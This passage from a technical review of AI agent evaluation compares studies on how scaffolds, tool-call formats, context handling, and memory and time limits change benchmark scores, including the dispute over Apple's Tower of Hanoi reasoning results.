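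In nine of the ten combinations of model and task type, the answer rate varied more across harnesses than scores on the shared questions did. In eight of the ten, those scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on clinical calculation, the answer rate ranged from 46% to 100%, while scores on the shared questions ranged only from 0.10 to 0.16. Much of the gap in answer rate came from the ZeroClaw harness, which hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 runs.

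This seems to result from additional demands, such as finishing on time and delivering the answer, though a model that gives no answer may not have had a correct one. ZeroClaw's reminder, which prompts the model when the answer file is missing, provides some evidence. Switching it on raised Qwen3.6's score on patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51, because the model had correct answers that it had not filed. But with a similar reminder switched on in Hermes, GPT-OSS-120B filed four more answers, all wrong.

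Grading rules can also increase the number of missing answers. In 14% of answers on calculation tasks and 17% on patient histories, the agent gave the answer in its final message but did not write it to the required file. Wang and colleagues accepted these answers. If they had graded only the files, one model's calculation scores would have fallen from 0.06–0.13 to 0.00–0.05, and the ranking of the harnesses would have changed.

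### Larger swings in three smaller experiments

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a much larger effect for a single model. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each question. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The planner-actor-rater scaffold divides the work into planning, acting and reviewing. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out.

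The biggest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder Level 2 questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. The 84% excludes 43 of the 258 planner-actor-rater runs, which ended because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its published software library could not process. This defect affected none of Opus's Level 2 runs with ReAct. Counting the excluded runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points, and counting them as passes widens it to 31.

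The crashed runs may have been harder than the rest. The error occurred after the software removed earlier web addresses from the history to save space, which happens in long runs. If long runs tend to involve hard questions, the true gap is probably below 28 points.

Another flaw in the comparison, which Starace acknowledges, is that ReAct used a different browsing tool and had no text editor, so the gap mixes the effect of the tools with that of the loop. The other two scaffolds had identical tools. When crashed runs are counted as failures, Opus's Level 2 scores with these two differed by 4 points, which could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20 points higher with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor.

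Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The results did not follow that pattern. Once he excluded the crashed runs, the largest gap between scaffolds was bigger for Opus than for the weaker Haiku. But GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference between any two scaffolds at either level. An evaluator can't assume that better models will eliminate scaffold problems, or that every strong model has them.

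Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran a smaller scaffold-swapping experiment on tau-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer. They tested three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. GPT-4o's average reward fell from 0.667 in the tool-calling scaffold to 0.400 in the ReAct one. Of the three models, it tied for first in one scaffold and came last in another.

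Each pair attempted only 15 tasks, once each, so the swing amounts to four tasks. When the researchers repeated an identical run for one pair, its score rose by two tasks, from 0.733 to 0.867. None of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant, and the researchers present the numbers only as estimates. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, which is somewhat better evidence of a scaffold effect than any one swing. Malformed tool calls can't explain why ReAct did worse, because it tolerates them better than the tool-calling scaffold, where they end the run.

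Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for the importance of scaffolds in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, with two runs per task in each of three harnesses.

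| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal harness kept the entire history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarized old steps, described the tools more briefly and retried failed calls. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times that between models.

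That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. The researchers chose models that were within a point of each other on a public coding leaderboard and deliberately built different harnesses. This design suits their claim, which is limited to comparable models, but it provides little evidence about how much scaffolds matter when models differ widely. They also report that two models swapped rank in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one run in 200.

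### An experiment with almost no scaffold effect

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. They revised a benchmark of demanding software tasks, repairing or discarding 480 of the original 731. They then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the 642 remaining tasks, counting one attempt at each. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

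| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in individual results, each scored as solved or failed. The model accounted for 2.7%, the task for 32%, and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.4%. None of these explained the remaining 65%.

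Inkling was the exception, scoring much lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds. The scaffold also affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, a difference that could affect scores under a tight token budget.

### The same effect as a share of different totals

The 0.3% from SWE-Bench Pro V2 and the 24% from MedicalHarness are shares of different totals. Wang and colleagues averaged each pair's results over all tasks of a kind, then split the variation in those averages. Averaging removes the differences between easy and hard tasks and much of the luck in individual runs. Dan and colleagues split the variation in individual results, so their total still includes both, which makes every other share look smaller.

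Suppose a model passes 60% of runs in one scaffold and 40% in another. If each scaffold has the same number of runs, the overall pass rate is 50%, and the variance of individual results is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each scaffold's pass rate differs from the overall rate by 0.1, so the variance due to the scaffold is 0.1² = 0.01. This is 4% of the variance in individual results, even though changing the scaffold moves the score by 20 percentage points. The scaffold accounts for all of the variation between the two average scores.

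To compare the experiments, we can leave out the task and the unexplained variation in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The model, scaffold and interaction then add up to 3.30% of the original total, of which the scaffold and interaction make up 0.65, or 20%. Leaving out the repeated runs in MedicalHarness gives 30%. So the two results are much closer than they first appear. Applying the same split to the published average scores from the other experiments gives the following shares:

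| Experiment | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalHarness, average of four kinds of task | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| GAIA Level 2, crashed runs counted as failures | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| GAIA Level 2, crashed runs excluded | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| tau-bench | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 80% | 9% | 11% |

These shares still partly reflect chance, especially for tau-bench, which used single attempts at 15 tasks. In the GAIA rows, excluding crashed runs more than doubles the combined share of the scaffold and interaction.

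The choice of models matters at least as much. In MedicalHarness, the variance between harnesses on clinical calculation was 0.18 times the variance between models when all five models were included. With only the three main models, the ratio rose to 0.82, although the harnesses and tasks were the same. A study will tend to find a larger scaffold share when its models are closer in ability.

The change in points is more useful than any of these shares for deciding a model's capability level. Inkling's 7.5-point change could easily move it across a threshold, even though the scaffold explains only 0.3% of the variance in individual results.

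### The disagreement that remains

The changes in points also differ between experiments, and the choice of total cannot explain this. Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 changed by less than 2 points on SWE-Bench Pro V2, while scores for earlier models from the same two families changed by 13 and 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified.

One possible reason is that a model that already solves 96% of the tasks has little room to improve. The 51 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 left more room, but GLM-5.3 still solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. Fifty-one tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect, but a difference of 13 points would probably have been visible.

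Another explanation is that the scaffolds in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were more alike in quality. All three were working coding agents, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately built a poor one. Their improved and full harnesses still differed by 9 points for GLM-5.1, so the poor baseline explains only part of the gap.

Dan and colleagues also removed many irrelevant obstacles before comparing the scaffolds. They corrected the tasks, patched the machines on which Pi or OpenCode would not install, and repeated attempts that infrastructure faults had ended without a pass. Scaffolds may matter less once these obstacles are gone, but the scaffold experiment could not test this because it did not run the same models and scaffolds on the tasks both before and after the repairs.

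A model can also solve different tasks in two scaffolds even when its average scores are similar. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks in mini-swe-agent that it failed in Pi, and 21 in Pi that it failed in mini-swe-agent, a net difference of six tasks. With one attempt per task, the results can't show how many of these 36 changes came from the scaffold and how many from luck.

### Removing an obstacle or doing the work

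If one scaffold clearly raises a model's score, researchers can't tell why from the scores alone. The scaffold may have removed an irrelevant demand, in which case the higher score is the better measure of the model. Or it may have done part of the work the evaluation was meant to test, so that the higher score overstates what the model can do.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues' transcripts contain signs of both. With the minimal harness, a model often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps or lost track of important information. The improved harness led to fewer malformed outputs and less repeated searching. The researchers conclude that it reduced noise without adding to the model's knowledge. Most of this looks like removing irrelevant demands.

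The full harness added checks that caught failed edits, test commands that had run no tests, and patches that broke something else. Like METR's standing reminder to check one's work, these checks may supply part of the target skill. For GLM-5.1, the move from the improved to the full harness accounted for 9 of the 13 points gained. But the full harness also retried malformed outputs, so those 9 points may come partly from supplying the target skill and partly from removing irrelevant failures. Experiments that switch one component at a time, such as the MH-Lab part of MedicalHarness, can separate the components' effects but can't show which components belong to the target skill.

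Zhang, Motaali and colleagues give a more extreme case from their benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent's task is to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, went through all the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When they ran seven models on one task in this scaffold, all seven submitted identical data.

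They then left those decisions to the models and graded the submitted records against the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four models still scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and the other two scored 0. An ordinary scaffold swap would have shown that the original scaffold was better, but not that it was better because it made the decisions itself.

The researchers propose a check that does not depend on scores. The evaluator lists the decisions that the claim covers and confirms that the scaffold leaves all of them to the model. If the scaffold makes any of them, the evaluator can hand those decisions back to the model or describe the result as the performance of the whole system. The evaluator can do this check by reading the scaffold's code before any run, as long as the claim is specific enough to identify the decisions it covers.

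But handing everything back to the model can create a new irrelevant demand. In the revised ComtradeBench, the model had to write out every record itself in one submission. Llama-3.3-70B could fetch the data but submitted nothing. On another task, the model had to return 750 records at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens, when the output limit was 6,000 or 12,000. This calculation would have shown before any run that no model could pass. The researchers excluded the task from their main results.

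## Experiments on tool-call format and context length

Some experiments change only the format in which a model must reply, or only how much of its history it receives. They test tool-call format and context length more directly than swapping a whole scaffold, which changes many things at once.

### How text becomes a tool call

A model's text becomes an action in five steps, and a correct intention can get lost at each of them.

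1. The scaffold adds a schema for each tool to the model's input, giving the tool's name, its purpose and its arguments. A vague schema can lead the model to the wrong tool.
2. The model writes its reply, including the call. Many scaffolds require JSON, a notation that puts names and values inside brackets and quotation marks. If the reply reaches its length limit, the call breaks off in the middle.
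3. A parser searches the reply. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list the possible results as a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string, and one missing bracket can turn a call into a malformed string.
4. The scaffold checks the arguments and runs the tool, which may have strict rules of its own.
5. The scaffold returns the result or an error message, and the model can try again. A vague message makes the mistake hard to repair, and some scaffolds end the run instead.

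Some services prevent malformed replies through constrained decoding. At each step, the software gives zero probability to any token that would break the format and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The reply then fits the format, but its content can still be wrong.

### Three ways to edit a file

Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, changed only the editing tool in a coding scaffold. Each of the 180 tasks used a file from React, a widely used library for building web pages. Bölük's software planted a small bug in the file, such as a flipped true-or-false value, and described it in plain English. Sixteen models (one more than in the title) tried to repair the files, with three runs per task. The grader compared each result with the original file, so a different but valid fix could fail.

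The patch tool, which OpenAI's Codex uses, takes a list of changes in a strict layout. The replace tool takes the old text and the new text, and the old text must match the file exactly, including spaces. Bölük's own tool, hashline, shows every line of the file with a short tag, and the model names the tags of the lines to change.

Patch was the worst format for nearly every model. About half of Grok 4's patches failed to apply, as did 46% of GLM-4.7's. Grok Code Fast 1 had the largest gain, from 6.7% of tasks solved with patch to 68.3% with hashline. Hashline's tags don't help a model find the bugs in these tasks, so the higher score is the better measure of its ability to fix them.

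Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite the experiment as showing a roughly tenfold improvement, but that figure is for only one model and is relative to the worst format. For Gemini 3 Flash, hashline scored 78.3%, 5 points above the best existing alternative.

### JSON, Python or plain words

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with short Python scripts by testing 14 models on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven models did at least as well with Python as with JSON, and GPT-5.6-Terra rose from 73.5% to 84.1%. The other three did worse with Python. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%.

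In scripts of several lines, these three models all wrote a backslash and the letter n, the code for a line break, instead of an actual line break, which crashed the script. The researchers attribute this to the models' age, but GPT-5.4-mini made the mistake and came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5-nano, which did not make it. An evaluator could not have predicted from release dates which models would have this problem.

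JSON calls can also fail on tasks where scripts succeed. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped issuing JSON calls when a task required more than about 70 at once, but its scripts handled 100.

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, dropped formal syntax altogether. Their prompt lists the tools, and the model writes YES or NO beside each. In simulated chats for a music venue and a mental health service, ten models chose exactly the right tools 69.1% of the time with JSON and 87.5% with the list. Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the test with 14 models and found a rise from 47.4% to 62.3%. The average gains are similar, but those for individual models often aren't:

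| Model | Gain in the original (points) | Gain in the replication (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +16.3 | +20.3 |
| GPT-5 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12.2 | −33.7 (partial data) |
| Kimi K2 | over +50 | −0.6 |

Differences between hosting services may explain some of this, since each host has its own software for handling JSON calls. The treatment of errors also affects the size of the gain. The replication counted 755 errors with JSON calls, but 627 of them came from two models, one of which has no built-in support for tool calls. Somma and colleagues scored both models at zero with JSON. Counting only replies that came back without errors would reduce the average gain from 14.9 to 10.4 points.

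Neither experiment isolates the effect of the format. The YES/NO prompt also includes instructions to think first and to judge every tool in turn, which could improve results by themselves. The tools took no arguments, so the results don't show whether the method would work for a call that needs a date or a file name.

The wording of the prompt can change the result even when the format is fixed. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that tools raise accuracy on questions a program can answer but make comparisons more sensitive to wording. It recommends testing several wordings.

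### Reasoning inside a required format

Some evaluations require the whole answer in a fixed format, so the model has to reason and format in the same text. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much this requirement lowers scores on mathematics, science and logic problems. Ten models answered in free text and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The grader tried to extract the answer even when the format was wrong, so a lower score mostly reflects worse reasoning rather than failed parsing.

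Asking for a format in the prompt without enforcing it lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight models, by amounts ranging from 0.9 points for OLMo 3.1 32B to 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it when the format was only requested, so constrained decoding was not the main cause of the losses. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, losing 59 points in mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, often because the model filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation.

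*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found much larger losses on 100 hard competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but JSON lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini's from 62.3% to 34.3%. When Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7%, so the longer instructions explain only 8 of the 36 points it lost with JSON.

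The remaining loss had different causes in the two models. Haiku's JSON answers often hit the output limit. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled the limit and no answers were cut off. Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning when a task is almost too hard for the model. That is plausible for GPT-4o-mini, but Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same score in free text, so the free-text score alone doesn't predict which model will lose points in JSON.

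Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model in mathematics. Their problems were easier on average, and their JSON had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's instructions were 1,774 characters long and also asked for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. The demand therefore depends on what the schema asks for, so "Answers in JSON" is too vague an entry for a list of additional skills.

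Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to function calls, where correct formatting is part of a correct action. Fan tested one such case. When GPT-4o-mini had to submit its answer through a function call, it scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text, because it wrote only the function's arguments and left out the intermediate steps. When the call was optional, it scored 57%, but it used the function on only 8 of the 100 problems.

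Letting the model reason first recovers most of the loss. In Fan's experiment, Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0% when it worked in free text before writing the JSON. Lee and colleagues had open-weight models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, which significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that six small Qwen models did better in JSON than in plain text on a letter-manipulation task when they reasoned freely first. Enforcing the format raised their scores slightly further.

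### One mechanism at a time in MH-Lab

These experiments mostly use single replies. For long agent runs, Wang and colleagues built, as part of MedicalHarness, a small scaffold called MH-Lab with three switches. With context management on, the model summarizes old history when the input gets long. With planning on, it keeps a plan that the scaffold shows at every turn. The scaffold lists every tool when direct tool exposure is on; otherwise the model has to search for a tool and then run it through a general command called tool_call.

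Two models attempted all 107 medical tasks with every mechanism on and with each mechanism off in turn, using three seeds. The table shows the mean score (from 0 to 1) with every mechanism on, and the change when one is off. A dagger marks changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Condition | Clinical calculation | Patient histories | Data processing | Web portals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, everything on | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
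| No context management | +0.01 | −0.12† | −0.04 | −0.39† |
| No planning | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| No direct tool exposure | 0.00 | −0.14† | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, everything on | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| No context management | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.17† |
| No planning | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.18† |
| No direct tool exposure | −0.04† | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.15† |

Most of the changes in score are too small to distinguish from zero, but a model can waste a lot of effort without its score changing. With the tools hidden, Qwen3.6 had calls rejected in 95 of 96 calculation runs and used three times as many tokens for the same score. Nearly all of the rejected calls followed a successful search. The model had found the right tool but called it by name instead of through tool_call.

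Removing this obstacle doesn't always reveal that a model can do the task. In the Hermes harness, turning off a similar search layer raised Qwen3.6's success rate on 12 web tasks from 17% to 50%. With the same change, GPT-OSS-120B went from using the browser in 3 of 24 runs to using it in all 24, but it still completed none of the tasks.

A displayed plan helped GPT-OSS-120B persist in the web portals, where its median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63 without one. It is less clear that the plan counts as a support there, because Wang and colleagues designed the web tasks partly to test whether agents can keep track of unfinished steps.

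### Three causes of failure on long tasks

An agent may fail late in a long task because its history no longer fits in the context window, because the scaffold cut or summarized away a detail the agent needed, or because the model failed to use a detail that was still in the input.

In MH-Lab's web runs without summaries, the history exceeded the hard input limit in 67 of 72 runs with Qwen3.6 and 48 of 65 with GPT-OSS-120B. MH-Lab deliberately set this limit at 65,536 tokens, well below what the models can take. In the commercial and open-source harnesses it tested at full window size, summaries occurred in only 2–5% of runs, so switching them off there could change at most that share of results.

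The scaffold also determines what happens when a run reaches the context limit. OpenClaw ends the run with an error, while Hermes drops part of the history and continues. With a window of 80,000 tokens, turning off summaries lowered Qwen3.6's score on patient histories from 0.62 to 0.44 in OpenClaw, but left it at 0.83 in Hermes.

There is less evidence about what trimming and summarizing lose. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better on patient histories without summaries, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to +0.20, so summaries might have hurt or helped. Hermes shortens tool outputs in nearly every run, but turning this off had no clear effect in the small samples tested.

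An experimenter can isolate poor use of input that fits in the context window only by lengthening the input while keeping the problem the same. Patel and colleagues did this by adding irrelevant tool schemas until the model saw 128 of them. Accuracy fell by 2.3% on average with JSON calls but did not fall with Python scripts. Each condition had 31 tasks, so the JSON loss is less than one task per model. Johnson and colleagues cite much larger losses from a 2025 study by Modarressi and others, in which some models lost 16 points after an extra 1,000 tokens and up to 50 points beyond 8,000. Those tests used earlier models, and the size of the effect probably depends on how hard it is to find the relevant text.

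Wang and colleagues also found lower accuracy in every harness when the evidence lay further back in a patient's history. But different questions tested the distant facts, and the agent had to fetch those facts from files, so distance may not be the only cause.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

An answer can also be too long for the space available. This possibility was central to a 2025 dispute over whether reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, fail at long puzzles because they cannot reason well enough.

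In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave such models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. They began to fail at about 8 disks, and on larger puzzles their accuracy fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that point, the models also wrote less thinking, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning and in carrying out exact steps.

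Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test failed to separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out every move. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000). Lawsen also showed that another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve those versions.

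The output limit can't directly explain failures at 8 disks, where the answer takes 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at 6 or 7 disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen withdrew that assumption and conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen then argued that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. One model had written this in its output.

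Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle and reported very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues' claim was also partly about whether models can carry out the algorithm, which this experiment does not test because a computer would execute the program.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but the model still failed at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and concludes that token limits were not the main cause of failure, since the models never ran out. In an answer printed in *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B,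 makes an illegal move at step 23 of 127 in the 7-disk puzzle, long before length could matter.

A constant rate of careless errors per move doesn't explain the results well either. If a model solves 97% of 5-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, and makes errors at the same rate on larger ones, it should solve about 78% of 8-disk puzzles and 37% of 10-disk puzzles. Actual accuracy fell more steeply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzles made even the early moves less reliable.

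Lawsen's objection holds for the impossible versions of River Crossing. When tested only on solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs, a solvable version that takes 11 moves.

The critics were right about the impossible puzzles and the very long answers, but these faults don't explain most of the Tower of Hanoi collapse. Evaluators could have found both faults before running a model by checking that each puzzle had a solution and multiplying the number of moves by the tokens per move to estimate the answer's length. Ruling out length as the cause of the collapse at 8 disks took further experiments.

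### Which demands to remove

Most format problems are easy to fix. An evaluator can list the tools directly, let the model reason before it formats, accept more than one way of making an edit, and return error messages that explain what went wrong. Reformatting in a second call is also possible, but it roughly doubles token use. These changes don't solve the underlying problem for the model, so they count as supports unless the claim is about working with a particular interface. Because no format suits every model, each new model needs a trial run. A designer can list correct syntax as an additional skill in advance, but would have needed a trial run to discover GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with line breaks.

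A larger context window is also an easy fix when the model allows it. Summaries need more care, because deciding what to keep can be part of the task. When an agent is fixing a bug, thousands of lines of routine test output are usually incidental, and the scaffold can trim them. But MedicalHarness's patient-history questions depend on facts recorded dozens of sessions earlier. Finding those facts is the skill being tested, so a scaffold that cut the history down to the relevant session would give away much of the answer. The same problem arises when testing a claim that an agent can manage a project for several days, because remembering earlier decisions is part of managing it.

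A model can show that it knows the Tower of Hanoi algorithm by writing a short program. But to show that it can carry out a long procedure without a mistake, it has to write out the full list of moves, and the output limit has to leave room for them.

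## Experiments on computing resources, time limits and tool faults

Even an agent that knows the method and formats every call correctly can fail because its container runs out of memory, its time runs out or a tool stops working. Some experimenters have measured the effects of memory and time limits by relaxing them. Others have broken tools on purpose to test whether agents can cope.

### Why containers get killed

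A container on a shared machine has two memory settings, a guaranteed allocation that the machine reserves for it and a hard limit. If the container exceeds the hard limit, the system kills it (an out-of-memory kill). A shortage of processor time only slows a program down.

If the two settings are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end a run, and coding agents produce large spikes. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured changes in memory use of up to 2.9 GB within one second and found that 98.5% of memory bursts came during tool calls.

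When Anthropic set up Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own machines, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability to solve them. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task. Anthropic's system used that amount as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, whereas the leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed it temporarily, so the two tests differed even though they followed the same specification.

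In *AOS-Bench* (2026), the agent's prompt lists 8 GB of memory for its container, and the container's settings include a limit of 8 GiB. The system doesn't enforce this limit, so an agent gains nothing by limiting its memory use to stay under it.

### Six resource settings

To measure the effect of resource limits, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. It used the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at each setting.

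| Change in the limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% (p < 0.001) | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
| 3x to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| 1x to no limit | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, the extra resources prevented nearly two thirds of the errors but had little effect on the score. Anthropic's engineers found that most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. The scores alone are weaker evidence for this. They rose by roughly 2 points while 3.7% of runs stopped crashing, so anywhere from almost none to about half of those runs may have passed.

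Above 3x, the error rate fell by 1.6 percentage points, and the success rate rose by more than twice that. Preventing those crashes could add at most 1.6 points, even if all those runs then passed. Unless chance inflated the rise, about 2 points must have come from runs that would not have crashed at 3x. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with plenty of memory can use methods that otherwise don't work, such as installing large libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

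One task, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python libraries for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other AI models code the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory.

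With a generous memory limit, the task measures whether a model can fit the network at all, while a tight limit tests whether it can do so using little memory. If the claim is only about statistics, using little memory is an additional skill and a larger container is a support. But if the claim is that the agent can work on small machines, a larger container removes part of what the task should test.

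The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, although its size varied. Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory. The smaller effect makes sense because these tasks need less memory.

### Time limits

A time limit also counts delays that have nothing to do with the agent's work. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that agents on Terminal-Bench 2 lost working time to slow replies and retries from the service hosting the model, and to slow downloads when several tasks shared one machine's network connection. Anthropic's engineers have noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's replies, but they have not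 measured this.

Gupta and colleagues ran 13 commercial models on the 89 tasks, five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without them. Removing the limits raised scores by an average of 5.6 points, but the gains varied widely:

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
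| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2 scored a point below Gemini 3 Flash with the time and memory limits and 8 points above it without them. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the one-point gap could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits but that models solved reliably without them. This suggests that time mattered more than memory, but the experiment removed both limits together, so it can't separate their effects.

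Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, changed only the time limit on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. At the default limit, more than half of the failed runs had timed out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% in Claude Code. These figures exclude infrastructure failures, which had ended roughly 27% of the original runs.

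GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic scaffold, but raising the time limit to as much as 32 times the default closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of the apparent difference in how well the scaffolds brought out the models' abilities was a difference in speed. With the longest limit, few runs timed out except those of the small Qwen 3.5 models, so most of the remaining failures had other causes.

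Speed can still be part of what an evaluation is meant to measure. A company that needs a broken website fixed within an hour would want to keep the time limit. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could carry out an attack has little reason to fail it for taking three hours instead of one, because an attacker can usually wait.

### Where to set the limits

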